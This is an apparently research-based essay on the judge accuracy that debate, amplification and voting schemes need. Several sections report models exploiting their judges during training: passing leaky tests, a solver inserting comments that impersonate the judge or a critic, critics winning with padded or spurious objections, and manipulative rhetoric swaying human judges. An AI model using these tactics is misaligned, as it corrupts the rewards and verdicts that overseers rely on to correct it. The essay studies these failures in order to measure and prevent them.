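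Tasks also varied widely around the average. Before training, Zhang had checked which tasks had leaky tests by sampling programs from the untrained model. On the 77 tasks this check flagged, 45.9% of the programs that earned a reward were false positives (they failed the extended tests), compared with 2.1% on the other 173 tasks. The original tests also gave 8.37 points more reward during training with no matching gain in ability, so anyone watching only the reward would have overestimated the model.

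Some of the harm may also have reached the held-out problems. On those with leaky original tests, the model trained on the original tests scored 1.6 points below the other model, which is more than the margin. The two models were level on problems with sound original tests. Zhang made this comparison only after seeing the data, and so treats the result as exploratory. Five tasks also account for most of the difference, and the pattern did not clearly recur in two other model families. The result is still a good reason to set a separate margin for the questions on which the judge is weakest.

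The false positives seem to have done little damage because their share of the rewarded programs did not grow during training. Most were mistakes that the untrained model already made. Zhang makes no claim about larger models or longer training, where a model has more opportunity to learn what the tests miss.

### J for each kind of answer

An average J can hide one kind of bad answer that the judge scores higher than good ones. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of good answers and 10% of bad answers, except for one kind of bad answer that it always accepts, which initially makes up 5% of the bad answers. The overall false-positive rate is 14.5% and J is about 0.76, which looks excellent. But that kind of bad answer always gets a reward of 1, while good answers average 0.9, so J measured against that kind alone is −0.1. Training will first remove the other bad answers, then replace good answers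 with the kind that the judge always accepts (own example).

A mistake that a model can learn to exploit needs a different standard from a random one. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) shows why in arithmetic. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", the model learned to write code with made-up output, and its accuracy fell to near zero. This kind of collapse can begin even when the false-positive rate is very low. When the checker instead rejected correct answers in a certain format, the model learned to avoid that format, and training was only slower.

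Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the proposals for debate and iterated amplification, has remarked that an overseer who fails 1% of the time shifts the reward by only 0.01. With rewards between 0 and 1, this is right if every answer has the same 1% chance of a wrong verdict. A shift that small cannot make bad answers score higher than good ones. But if 1% is an average over many answers, the overseer may be failing every time on one kind of answer that makes up 1% of the total. The reward for that kind is then wrong by a full point, and training pushes the model to produce more of it.

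J can also shrink during training, because a stronger model makes mistakes that are harder to spot. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, a judge without access to the correct answers caught 68% of wrong answers from weak models but only 17% from strong ones. If such a judge accepted 85% of correct answers from both, J would fall from 0.53 to 0.02 (own calculation, with the 85% assumed). J may therefore be well above zero at the start of training and near zero by the end, so researchers need to measure it on the model's current answers throughout training.

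These complications may explain why real judges seem to need a higher accuracy than the theory implies. Gupta and Joshi report that Yan and colleagues trained a model with judges of different quality. Judges at most 81% accurate made the model worse than it was before training, while judges at least 92% accurate improved it. If errors were random and equally common on good and bad answers, 81% accuracy would mean a J of 0.62, far above the point where learning should fail. In that setting, raising accuracy from 81% to 92% was worthwhile regardless of its effect on training speed, but raising it from 70% to 80% might have had no value.

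Above the danger zone, better judges have improved trained models fairly little. The survey describes a small model that rechecks the answers a rule-based checker rejects. It improved the trained model by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step take 6% longer. Another checker was far more accurate than the standard one on a fixed set of answers, yet using it for rewards added only 0.8 points. A laboratory would do better to state the smallest worthwhile gain in terms of the trained model's performance, then run a short training trial to see how much judge accuracy that gain requires.

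Such a trial needs a run with random verdicts for comparison. Random rewards have a J of zero, so a model should learn nothing from them, but in one experiment in the survey they raised a Qwen model's score on a mathematics test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Other model families gained little or got worse, and researchers still disagree about the cause. Without the random run, a laboratory could credit its judge with an improvement that the model would also have made with random verdicts.

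## Allowing for models that learn to exploit the judge

Researchers usually measure a judge's accuracy on answers from a model that has not yet trained against that judge. Training then favours whatever the judge accepts, including some wrong answers, so the model can learn to earn high scores by exploiting the judge's mistakes instead of doing the task well. This is called reward hacking, and it can make a 5-point accuracy advantage measured before training much larger or much smaller by the end.

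### How quickly a judge's accuracy goes out of date

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small language models on school mathematics problems, with other language models as judges. Each judge saw the problem and the proposed solution but not the correct answer. The judges stayed fixed during training, and there was no debate. Wang set each judge's threshold so that the judge accepted 80% of correct solutions at the start, then tracked how many wrong solutions passed.

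The table gives the results for the smaller model, which has half a billion parameters and solved 33% of held-out problems before this training.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted late in training | Problems solved after 150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, 1 billion parameters | 43% | 99% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 45% | 99% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 27% | 86% | 25% |
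| OLMo 2, 7 billion | 27% | 89% | 21% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 28% | 76% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 16% | 47% | 33% |

All of these judges started with a J of at least 0.35 (own calculation). The model should have improved if their verdicts had stayed that informative, but it stayed level at best, and training with the weakest judges ruined it. By late in training, the J of the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge had fallen from 0.54 to 0.14 or less (own calculation). The strongest judge also made mistakes, such as accepting a solution that was correct until the model added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31.

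Three of the judges accepted almost the same share of wrong answers at the start, but by the end they accepted between 76% and 89%. The two larger Qwen judges were 10 points apart before training and 39 points apart late in training. A test before training would have identified the better of those two but badly underestimated its advantage. Across all 12 pairings of model and judge, judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones at the start tended to be exploited less, with a correlation of −0.69 and a 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14.

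These are small models, and Wang ran each pairing only two to four times. The smaller model also had little to gain from any judge, since rewarding it with the correct answers raised its accuracy by only about 2 points, which may be noise. The larger model gained about 5 points when rewarded with the correct answers and no more than 4 with any judge.

### Debate against a judge that stays fixed

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested whether debate prevents this kind of decline in reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a language model supplies the rewards. Some of them had also worked on the 2024 comparison of debate with consultancy, which used debaters that had not been trained to win.

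They trained a model in the same class as Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on problems like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model whose weights didn't change during training. On its own, the judge could solve about 67% of the held-out problems. The trained model started slightly below that and soon passed it, so the judge was weaker than the model it supervised for most of the training.

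In the baseline, the model wrote a solution and the judge voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. The model's reward was the share of votes in its favour. In debate, the same model also played a critic and wrote a short objection before the judge voted. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, the critic's was the remaining share, and the model trained in both roles at once. A third version replaced the judge with the correct answers, to show how well the model could do with perfect verdicts.

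To track the judge's performance, they calculated the correlation between its verdicts and the truth. Like J, this correlation is 1 for perfect verdicts and 0 for verdicts that carry no information. In the baseline, the correlation fell steadily and the reward kept rising, while the model's accuracy climbed, peaked and then declined. With debate, the correlation stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy stayed close to its peak.

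At their peaks, the baseline solved 72.6% of held-out problems, debate solved 74.7%, and training on the correct answers reached 77.3%. Debate therefore gained about 2 points and closed 45% of the gap:

performance gap recovered = (74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) = 2.1 / 4.7 ≈ 0.45

If the ceiling is 100% instead of 77.3%, the same gain closes only 8% of the gap (own calculation). On these figures, a laboratory that required a gain of 3 points would reject debate, while one that required a third of the achievable improvement would adopt it.

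Kenton and colleagues consider the sustained accuracy more important than the higher peak. Finding the peak requires correct answers, and a laboratory that had them would train on them. Without them, it can see only the reward, which keeps rising after accuracy starts to fall. The 2-point gain is the difference between two laboratories that both somehow stop training at peak accuracy. If both train for too long, debate's advantage is larger, because only the baseline's accuracy has fallen.

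The evidence for the difference in peaks is also weaker than it looks. There were three baseline runs, four debate runs with varying word limits and prompts, and one run with correct answers. The analysis gives a 99.9% probability that debate has the higher peak, but it treats several answers to the same problem as independent. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it overconfident.

The transcripts help explain the baseline's decline. The solver learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or a critic, and did so in about 90% of solutions by the time training was 30% complete and in almost all of them by 60%. Over the same period, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With debate, the solver still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed, but it did not learn to impersonate the judge or a critic. Kenton and colleagues say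 they do not fully understand why debate kept the judge's performance stable.

### The starting level and the rate of decline

In another experiment, they weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than fifty words. With this judge, the baseline declined fastest, debate declined more slowly, and debate with a third turn, in which the solver answered the critic, declined slowest. Accuracy with the weakened judge and three turns was almost the same as with the normal judge and two. The extra turn had made no difference with the normal judge, whose performance was already holding up.

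The weakened judge with three turns started with a lower correlation with the truth than the normal judge with two turns, but both correlations fell at about the same rate. Kenton and colleagues therefore suggest that the rate of decline may matter more than the starting level, although a lower starting level did slow learning.

If they are right, a study needs two numbers to describe a method, its starting J and how fast J falls during training, and most studies report only the first. In an example of my own that assumes steady declines, method X starts with a J of 0.6 and loses 0.05 every 100 training steps, while method Y starts at 0.5 and loses 0.01. X is ahead for the first 250 steps, but after 1,000 steps it is down to 0.1 and Y is still at 0.4. To match Y's average J over those 1,000 steps, X would have to start 0.2 ahead instead of 0.1, which is 10 points of balanced accuracy instead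 of 5.

Researchers can't yet predict how quickly a model will learn to exploit a judge without training the model against it. Kenton and colleagues say that reward hacking gets worse when the judge is weaker than the model, which suggests that the rate depends on the gap between them. Wang tested this with two comparisons chosen in advance. In both, the judge with the larger lead over its model was fooled sooner, the opposite of what we would expect if the gap determined the rate. But only one of the 12 pairings had a judge smaller than the model, and Wang says that 12 are too few to separate the effect of the gap from that of the judge's own quality. A laboratory therefore can't assume that a judge with a larger lead will take longer to fool.

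### Critics who exploit the judge

In a debate, a critic helps the judge by arguing against the solver, but the critic is also rewarded for persuading the judge. When Kenton and colleagues set no limit on the length of critiques, the critic wrote more and more and soon won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long arguments. Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words prevented this. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead players to exploit the judge by default unless the rules restrict the players. However, a critic limited to 100 words may be unable to explain a subtle error.

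Their 2-point gain therefore comes from a version of debate that they had already adjusted to stop one form of cheating. Without similar limits, a laboratory might get no gain. It also can't rely on instructions to keep the critic honest. A critic prompted to confirm correct solutions often did so early in training, but by the end it rarely conceded and behaved no differently from a critic prompted to attack. Measuring debate's gain with a prompted but untrained critic therefore tests a more honest critic than training will produce.

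The same pressure can also override bad instructions. When Kenton and colleagues told the solver to give wrong answers, it learned during training to ignore them and reached about the same peak accuracy as before. Telling models to behave badly is therefore a mild test of a method, since models that have learned to deceive might not change so easily.

Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, who trained a Qwen model on easier mathematics problems. The solver became more accurate in that experiment too, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections, and the judge's verdicts got worse. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the choice of problems explains the difference. The Qwen model could already solve most of them, and they think this is why Wells and colleagues limited its reasoning to 768 tokens (short pieces of text), which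 artificially weakened it.

A model can improve even while its judge gets worse. Suppose 80% of the solver's answers are correct, and the judge accepts 80% of the correct ones and 30% of the wrong ones. The judge's accuracy is 78%. After the critic learns to object to everything, the judge accepts only 25% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones. Accuracy falls to 39%, worse than a coin flip, but J is still positive, at 0.2, so correct answers still earn more reward than wrong ones (own example). The laboratory may tolerate such a critic if it only wants a better solver, but not if people will also use the debates to check the finished model's answers.

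### A cheaper test, and a disagreement about training the critic

Full training runs are expensive, so *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (Arcadia Alignment, 2026) used a cheaper substitute. For each question, a model wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution, and a weaker judge scored every solution-critique pair. The paper then calculated how often the solution the judge rated best out of 10 or 20 would be correct. Selecting from more solutions imitates more training because it favours whatever the judge rates highly.

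The experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the debater, mainly with a Qwen judge, on 28 questions that the debater usually got wrong. On programming problems, choosing the solutions the judge rated highest made the selected answer less likely to be correct. Adding a critic reversed this, and a rebuttal from the solver raised accuracy further. On visual puzzles, selecting by the judge's ratings alone improved accuracy by about 20 points. On formal proofs, a critic helped but a rebuttal did harm. Evidently, a protocol can improve accuracy under this selection pressure on one kind of task and reduce it on another.

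Selecting the strongest critiques, in contrast, made no significant difference. On this evidence, an ordinary prompted critic is as good as a trained one. Kenton and colleagues concluded the opposite from preliminary experiments, in which debate against a fixed critic performed the same as the baseline or worse. One possible reason for the disagreement is that a solver in a long training run can learn the habits of a fixed critic, whereas a solver choosing among 50 solutions to a single question cannot. Arcadia Alignment also warns that its method gets noisier as it selects critiques more strictly, so it could have missed a small benefit.

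Another weakness of selection as a substitute for training is that it treats each question separately, so it can't show a model learning one trick that works on every question. The impersonation in the baseline of Kenton and colleagues was such a trick. They also found signs that these tricks spread from one question to another more easily than mathematical skill does. A good result from selection is therefore a reason to run a training trial but can't replace one, while a bad result may be reason enough to drop the protocol.

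The test cost about $500 per question with rebuttals included. Rebuttals account for about 95% of the model calls, so a laboratory that left them out could test far more questions for the same money (own calculation).

### Rhetoric and human judges

Nobody has published a comparable training experiment with human judges, who are too slow and expensive to supply so many verdicts. The nearest evidence comes from *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), in which language models debated which of two suspects was guilty in four detective stories with known solutions. In some debates, one side used a manipulative technique, such as adding jargon, padding its case, leaning on an early impression or using logical fallacies. That side was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. Each of 369 participants judged one debate.

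The techniques moved verdicts by an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the side using them, with a 95% interval from 2.9 to 14.2. The estimates for the individual techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant on its own. Only 30% of people correctly identified the manipulative side, and they were less likely to choose it than everyone else was (48% against 63%).

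One response would be to treat 8.6 points as a safety margin, so that a laboratory needing a gain of 3 points would require about 12 before training. In the COVID-19 study, debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. If only the false side had used such rhetoric, and it had worked equally well on those judges, accuracy would have ended at about 62%, erasing the gain. At the ends of the interval, accuracy would have been about 4 points above or 7 points below its level before the debate (own calculations, applying the shift to the log-odds of a verdict, as Liu and colleagues' statistical model does).

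That calculation is a useful stress test, but subtracting 8.6 points from every measured gain could overcorrect, because an honest debater can use rhetoric too. If both sides learn the same techniques and use them equally well, the shifts may largely cancel, although the verdicts could come to depend more on style and less on evidence.

Liu and colleagues built their debates in a way that probably makes the effect larger than in a typical exchange. They kept a manipulated debate only if it swayed at least one of six language-model judges in the intended direction and none in the other, and otherwise generated a new one. They also rewrote only the manipulative side's speeches, so the opponent's rebuttal still answered the original, plainer version and could not point out the padding or the fallacy. The padded speeches also contained an extra supporting reason, so their effect was not purely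 stylistic.

Other features of the experiment suggest the opposite. The debaters followed written instructions for four techniques, but a model trained on thousands of human verdicts could learn and combine techniques that nobody thought to test. The solver in the mathematics experiment, for example, learned impersonation without anyone suggesting it.

The effect in percentage points also depends on how accurate the judge is to begin with. A shift in log-odds that lowers a judge's accuracy by 9 points from 50% would lower it by only about 4 points from 90% (own calculation). The participants in the detective study were right only about half the time overall, so their accuracy was unusually easy to change.

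Liu and colleagues also report that judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. This 22-point gap is more than twice the effect of the rhetoric, but it is harder to interpret because each story had a fixed speaking order. The truthful side went first in two stories and second in the other two, so the gap may partly reflect which stories were easier. Still, a debate study should vary the order within each question, because a model that could choose when to speak might learn to exploit an order effect.

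A gain is the difference in judge accuracy between two methods, and manipulation can lower the baseline's accuracy too. A consultant who argues alone can use jargon and padding with nobody to object. In the mathematics experiment, the baseline lost more accuracy under training than debate did, so debate's advantage grew. Subtracting a loss only from debate would have moved the estimated gain in the wrong direction.

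### Judges who can check only a little

A natural way to make a judge harder to exploit is to let it check some claims. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) argues that a larger judge, or a more varied set of judges, does not solve the problem when checking an answer is harder than finding a plausible one. Judges that are shown an answer and then score it all tend to miss errors in answers that look right. The paper proposes making the judge commit to its own answer before it sees the one it will score. It treats debate as a separate safeguard, because an opponent may expose the error.

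Being able to check a few claims can make a judge less accurate if the judge gives the checks too much weight. A dishonest debater can make many true but irrelevant claims. Suppose (own example) that 95% of the honest debater's claims and 85% of the dishonest debater's are true, and that a judge who relies on the arguments alone is right 70% of the time. If the judge instead checks one claim from a randomly chosen side, then sides with the speaker if it is true and with the opponent if it is false, accuracy falls to 55%, because most of both debaters' claims are true.

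The argument shows that a small amount of checking does not necessarily bring even a small gain, not that checking is harmful in general. The judge in the example would do better by ignoring a confirmation that proves little, or by checking the claim that decides the debate. A study should give its judges the same number of checks they will have in practice, since a result with unlimited checks, or with none, may not hold there.

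### Putting exploitation into the required gain

The best approach is to measure the gain after the model has had a chance to exploit the judge:

1. State the smallest worthwhile gain as an improvement in the trained model's accuracy over a model trained with the baseline method, for the same cost.
2. Fix the stopping point in advance, using only information that would be available without correct answers, such as the number of training steps or the budget. Do not compare the two methods at their peaks.
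3. Train both on questions with known answers, but keep those answers out of the rewards. At regular intervals, record the model's accuracy on held-out questions and both of the judge's error rates.
4. Continue for at least as long as the real training run would last. If that is too expensive, use fewer questions. When Kenton and colleagues trained on a fifth of their problems, the same pattern of reward hacking appeared sooner.

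If training isn't feasible, researchers can still select among many sampled answers to see whether accuracy rises or falls as the judge's approval increases. This also works with human judges if they score a modest number of answers to each question.

A laboratory that can do neither should write down the losses it assumes for both methods, in the same unit as the gain:

required gain before training = gain needed after training + loss under the new method − loss under the baseline

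Suppose the laboratory needs debate to beat the baseline by 3 points after training, and expects debate to lose 6 points during training. If the baseline is an AI consultant that would also lose 6, debate must be 3 points ahead before training. If the baseline is a person working without AI, who has no debater to mislead them, debate must be 9 points ahead. If the baseline would lose 10, debate could start 1 point behind and still be worth adopting (own examples).

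The assumed losses will often be little better than guesses, so the laboratory should repeat the calculation with the lowest and highest values it finds plausible. If the measured gain passes with one value and fails with the other, more precise measurements of untrained models will not settle the decision, and the next experiment should be a training run.

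## Why many-step schemes may need only a small advantage at each step

A judge only slightly better than chance may be enough if a scheme can collect many verdicts on the same question and combine them, because later verdicts can outweigh an early mistake. This argument applies mainly to verdicts that are steps in a long chain, as in iterated amplification.

### Combining agents multiplies their failures

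When any one failure can ruin the result, a process with ten steps that each fail 1% of the time will fail about 10% of the time. If each round of amplification combines ten decisions from the round before, a failure rate of one in a million grows to 63% after six rounds (own calculation).

Paul Christiano described this problem in 2016 and called the remedy reliability amplification: combining several copies of a system that usually works into a group that fails much less often. Iterated amplification would then alternate between a procedure that adds capability and one that removes failures. He assumes that each agent has a small probability ε of being adversarial, whatever the question, and treats agents that fail on particular questions as a separate problem.

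Engineers deal with faulty computers by running a calculation three times and taking the majority result. If each run errs independently with probability e, the majority is wrong when two or three runs are wrong:

error of the majority = 3e²(1 − e) + e³ = 3e² − 2e³

Taking the majority of three independent votes cuts an error rate of 1% to 0.03%, a 34-fold reduction. It cuts an error rate of 40% only to 35.2%, a small gain for three times as many votes. But the majority decisions of three such groups can themselves be put to a majority vote, and so on. This lowers the 40% error rate to 28.4% with 9 votes, 19.7% with 27, 10.1% with 81, 2.8% with 243 and 0.2% with 729 (own calculations). Any starting error rate below 50% falls towards zero as more rounds are added.

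This works when every sound copy gives the same answer. An agent that drafts a plan can be right in many ways, so Christiano proposed a different vote. Three agents discuss a decision, each proposes an action, and they vote on which proposals they approve of. The group then picks at random among the most approved. When ε is small, two adversarial agents rarely appear together, so nearly all the risk comes from groups with exactly one, which occur with probability about 3ε. If the other two agents can't tell good proposals from bad ones, the bad one wins a third of the time. The group then fails with probability about ε, which is no better than a single agent.

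Any ability to recognise the bad proposal improves on this. If the bad proposal wins a quarter of the time instead of a third, the group's failure rate is 0.75ε. Christiano hopes that agents with any non-negligible advantage could repeat the procedure, treating each group as a member of a larger group, until failures are rare. If each round multiplies the failure rate by 0.75, cutting failures tenfold takes about eight rounds and 6,561 agents. If the bad proposal won only one time in 30, a single vote among three agents would achieve the same reduction (own calculations). A slight advantage could therefore be enough in principle, but a larger one would require far fewer rounds and agents.

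### When capability and reliability can rise together

Agents that spend time arguing and voting have less time for the task itself, so reliability amplification costs some capability. Suppose a round of capability amplification adds Δ′ units of capability and multiplies the failure rate by R′, while a round of reliability amplification costs Δ units and divides the failure rate by R. Christiano's condition for making progress on both is

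Δ′ / log R′ > Δ / log R

The left side is the capability gained for each unit of reliability lost, and the right side is the capability lost in regaining that unit. For example, suppose a capability round adds one unit of capability and multiplies failures by ten. A voting procedure that removes a quarter of failures must run about eight times to compensate, so each run can reduce capability by at most an eighth of a unit. A procedure that cuts failures 100-fold could reduce it by almost two units (own example). A small advantage at recognising good proposals is enough only if using it reduces capability very little.

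Christiano considered it plausible, but far from certain, that some procedure meets this condition. This is more likely if a vote can turn ε into something like ε², as the three-way majority does, because squaring a small enough ε more than offsets multiplying it by any fixed factor. But if each capability round multiplies failures by ten, a three-way majority more than offsets the increase only when the failure rate starts below about 1 in 300 (own calculation).

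Christiano gives a reason for optimism in *Universality and security amplification*. If copies of him each behaved destructively on one day in a million, a large group of them would very rarely have two behaving destructively on the same day. The size of the group still matters if two are enough to mislead it. The chance of this is just under one in a billion with 45 members, but about one in two million with 1,000 (own calculations).

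### What boosting adds

Robert Schapire proved a similar result in machine-learning theory in 1990. He showed that any procedure that can always find a rule slightly better than guessing can be turned into one that finds highly accurate rules. The best-known method for doing this is AdaBoost, which he developed with Yoav Freund. It finds a rule, gives more weight to the training examples that the rule got wrong, finds another rule for the reweighted examples, and so on. The final classifier is a weighted vote of all the rules.

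If every rule is right on at least 50% + γ of the weighted examples, then after T rounds the share of training examples that the vote gets wrong is at most

exp(−2γ²T)

To guarantee an error rate of 1% or less on its training examples, AdaBoost needs 231 rules that are each 60% accurate, 922 that are 55% accurate or 23,026 that are 51% accurate (own calculations). Good results on new examples also require enough training data.

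Boosting requires the procedure to beat chance however the examples are weighted, which is impossible if every available rule gets the same example wrong, because all the weight could be on that example. It doesn't require independent errors, because each new rule makes up for the mistakes of earlier ones. It does need correct labels to choose which examples to emphasise, and an overseer doesn't have these for questions that people can't answer. So although the theorem supports the idea that slight advantages can add up, a laboratory couldn't apply it directly to a judge's verdicts on such questions.

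### A million steps without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) tested repeated voting on a long computation in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. Their system, MAKER, solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for 20 disks has 1,048,575 moves. In earlier work, leading reasoning models that had to write out the whole solution usually succeeded with up to five or six disks (31 or 63 moves) but almost always failed with more.

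MAKER uses a separate call to GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, for each move. The prompt contains the rules, a strategy for choosing the next move, the previous move and the current position, and the model returns the next move and the resulting position. MAKER repeats the call until one answer has k more votes than any other, then passes that answer to the next step. It discards answers that are longer than 750 tokens or break the required format, because such answers are more often wrong.

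Suppose each vote is right with probability p, and every wrong vote goes to the same wrong answer, which is the worst case. Then

chance that the right answer wins = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

Each extra vote in the required lead multiplies the odds of choosing the right answer by p/(1 − p). Meyerson and colleagues measured the model's error rate on a sample of moves and calculated that requiring a lead of three votes would give at least a 95% chance of a perfect solution. MAKER made no errors with voting. The model erred on roughly one move in 1,000, so it would have made about 1,000 errors without voting (own calculation).

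This is good evidence that voting can remove rare errors from a very long chain, but much weaker evidence that a small advantage is enough, because GPT-4.1-mini was right on about 99.9% of moves, not 55%. The researchers also gave it the strategy, and every move had exactly one right answer. A preliminary experiment on multiplication was closer to a judge's work, because the model had to find its own way of splitting the problem, and other calls voted on which proposed split or solution to use. With enough votes, the system solved every problem with five-digit numbers and 95% of those with six-digit numbers.

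Voting takes little computation only when each vote covers a small step. Two long answers rarely match in every detail, so voting on them requires many more samples before one answer has a clear lead. With a model that is 99% accurate per step, voting once every 1,000 steps of a million-step task takes more than 10,000 times as much computation as voting at every step (own calculation from Meyerson and colleagues' formulas).

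### How many votes a weak judge needs

The same formulas apply to judges far less accurate than GPT-4.1-mini was on those moves. Suppose a task has a million steps, a judge chooses between a right and a wrong answer at each one, and the judge's errors are independent. The table shows how many votes a laboratory needs for a 90% chance of getting every step right (own calculations).

| Judge accuracy | Lead needed | Average votes per step | Votes for the whole task |
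|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 402 | 20,100 | 20.1 billion |
| 52% | 201 | 5,025 | 5.0 billion |
| 55% | 81 | 810 | 810 million |
| 60% | 40 | 200 | 200 million |
| 70% | 19 | 48 | 48 million |
| 80% | 12 | 20 | 20 million |
| 90% | 8 | 10 | 10 million |
| 95% | 6 | 6.7 | 6.7 million |

Under these assumptions, even a judge with 51% accuracy can supervise a million steps. But raising its accuracy to 52% cuts the number of votes needed to a quarter. Going from 55% to 60% also cuts it to about a quarter, while going from 90% to 95% cuts it by only a third.

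Near chance, the cost is roughly proportional to 1/(2p − 1)². One factor of 1/(2p − 1) comes from the lead. To make the whole task succeed 90% of the time, the odds in favour of the right answer at each step must be about 9.5 million to one. Each vote of lead multiplies the odds by p/(1 − p), so the lead must be

k ≈ ln(9.5 million) / ln(p/(1 − p)) ≈ 16.1 / ln(p/(1 − p))

When p is close to 50%, ln(p/(1 − p)) is close to 2(2p − 1), so k is about 8/(2p − 1).

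The other factor comes from the time it takes to build up that lead. A vote for the right answer raises its lead by one and a vote for the wrong answer lowers it by one, so the lead grows by p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 per vote on average. Dividing the required lead by this rate gives

votes per step ≈ k / (2p − 1) ≈ 8 / (2p − 1)²

For a choice between one right and one wrong answer, 2p − 1 is the judge's J. The number of votes needed therefore falls with the square of J, and the same absolute gain saves a larger share of them when J is small. To halve the number of votes, a judge's accuracy must rise by 0.4 percentage points from 51%, 2 from 55%, 4 from 60% or about 7.5 from 70% (own calculations). If each verdict costs the same with and without debate, a laboratory that wants to halve its votes could accept a much smaller gain for a judge near chance than for a good one.

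The number of votes needed per step depends much less on the length of the task than on how far the judge's accuracy is above chance. A judge with 55% accuracy needs about 460 votes per step for a task of a thousand steps, 810 for a million and 1,150 for a billion (own calculations). A laboratory can therefore misjudge the number of steps by a factor of a thousand and still choose roughly the right smallest worthwhile gain, but it needs a precise estimate of the judge's advantage over chance.

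### A positive J is enough only if the votes are combined well

If a judge accepts or rejects one answer at a time, a simple majority may be the wrong rule for combining repeated votes. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 70% of wrong ones. J is 0.2, the same as for a judge who picks the right answer out of two 60% of the time, but a majority vote would accept nearly all answers, including wrong ones. If the laboratory knows these rates, it can instead accept only answers that get at least 33 of 40 votes, which reduces both error rates to about 5% (own calculation).

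Aksu (2026) derives a general rule for checks of this kind in *Odds Law*. If a check accepts correct answers at rate β and wrong answers at rate α, each pass multiplies the odds that the answer is correct by β/α. When J is positive, β/α is greater than 1, so passing enough independent checks can raise the odds as high as the laboratory wants.

Even with that result, not every way of using the checks is practical. Suppose a judge accepts 60% of correct answers and 50% of wrong ones, and half of the proposed answers are correct. An answer that passes 26 independent checks in a row is at least 99% likely to be correct. But a correct answer passes all 26 only about twice in a million attempts, so the laboratory would have to generate more than a million answers, on average, to accept one. If it instead accepted answers that passed more than 55% of about 530 independent checks, it would reach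 the same reliability after trying about two answers (own calculations).

### Checks that rarely catch an error

A small chance of catching an error can also add up when a person checks different parts of the same claim. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* analyses a person who questions a language model about a fixed claim. In each round the person checks one detail. They reject the claim as soon as a check fails, and accept it once enough checks have passed. The analysis needs two error bounds for each round:

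- q is the highest probability that a false claim passes a check that the person carries out correctly, however the model answers.
- 1 − c is the highest probability that the person carries out the check incorrectly.

In the worst case, every incorrectly performed check passes. The probability that a false claim survives n rounds is then at most

(1 − c(1 − q))ⁿ

This bound requires q and c to hold in every round, whatever happened in earlier rounds and even if the model chooses its answers to confuse the person. Unlike the voting formulas, it doesn't assume that rounds are independent.

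One mistaken failure is enough for the person to reject a true claim. If the model gives an adequate answer with probability at least a, the analysis guarantees only that the person will accept a true claim with probability at least (a × c)ⁿ. More rounds give better protection against false claims but make the person more likely to reject a true one.

In one example, a model has multiplied two matrices (tables of numbers), and a person can check the product by redoing the whole calculation or by running five quick randomised tests, each of which misses a wrong product at most half the time. The targets are to accept at most 5% of false claims and at least 90% of true ones. With the paper's assumed values for human reliability, the five tests meet both targets, accepting 3.3% of false claims and 91.1% of true ones. Redoing the calculation misses the first target, accepting 6.2% of false claims,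 because a person is more likely to slip in one long calculation. The comparison depends on those assumptions, and redoing the calculation also meets both targets if it is half as mentally demanding as assumed.

Suppose a model claims that a conference schedule satisfies 100 requirements, and an organiser checks one at random in each round. A bad schedule may break only one requirement, so a correct check may catch it only 1% of the time. If the organiser carries out 90% of checks correctly, a schedule must pass 332 checks to bring the risk of accepting a bad one below 5%. But the guaranteed probability of accepting a good schedule is then 0.9³³², which is practically zero. To guarantee a 90% probability of accepting a good schedule, the organiser and the model together could fail in at most about one round in 2,800 (own calculations). A 1% chance of catching an error in each round is therefore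 enough only if good schedules almost never fail a check by mistake.

Repeating each check until one result leads by four would make mistakes rare enough, if the organiser's slips are independent and the model always answers adequately. This takes about five attempts per check, or 1,500 in all (own calculation). Nobody has yet measured how reliably people carry out such checks, and the paper's simulations use a second language model in place of the person.

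### The assumptions that carry the conclusion

A small advantage at each step is enough for a voting scheme only under these conditions:

- **The task splits into small steps with recognisable answers.** Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy for the puzzle and only tested whether the model could carry it out. Dividing a research project or a legal argument into steps this simple could be as hard as the original task.

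- **The judge beats chance at every step, not just on average.** Suppose a judge is 55% accurate on all but one of a million steps and 45% accurate on the last. With the required lead of 81 votes, the chance of getting that step right is less than one in ten million, and more votes make it even smaller (own calculation). The advantage can also vanish on hard questions. In the simulations in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned Claude Sonnet 4.6 about its answers. On graduate-level science questions, it accepted 67% of correct answers and 15% of wrong ones without any revision. On harder questions from Humanity's Last Exam, it accepted 25% of correct answers and 32% of wrong ones. J fell from 0.52 to −0.07 (own calculation), although the negative value may be noise.

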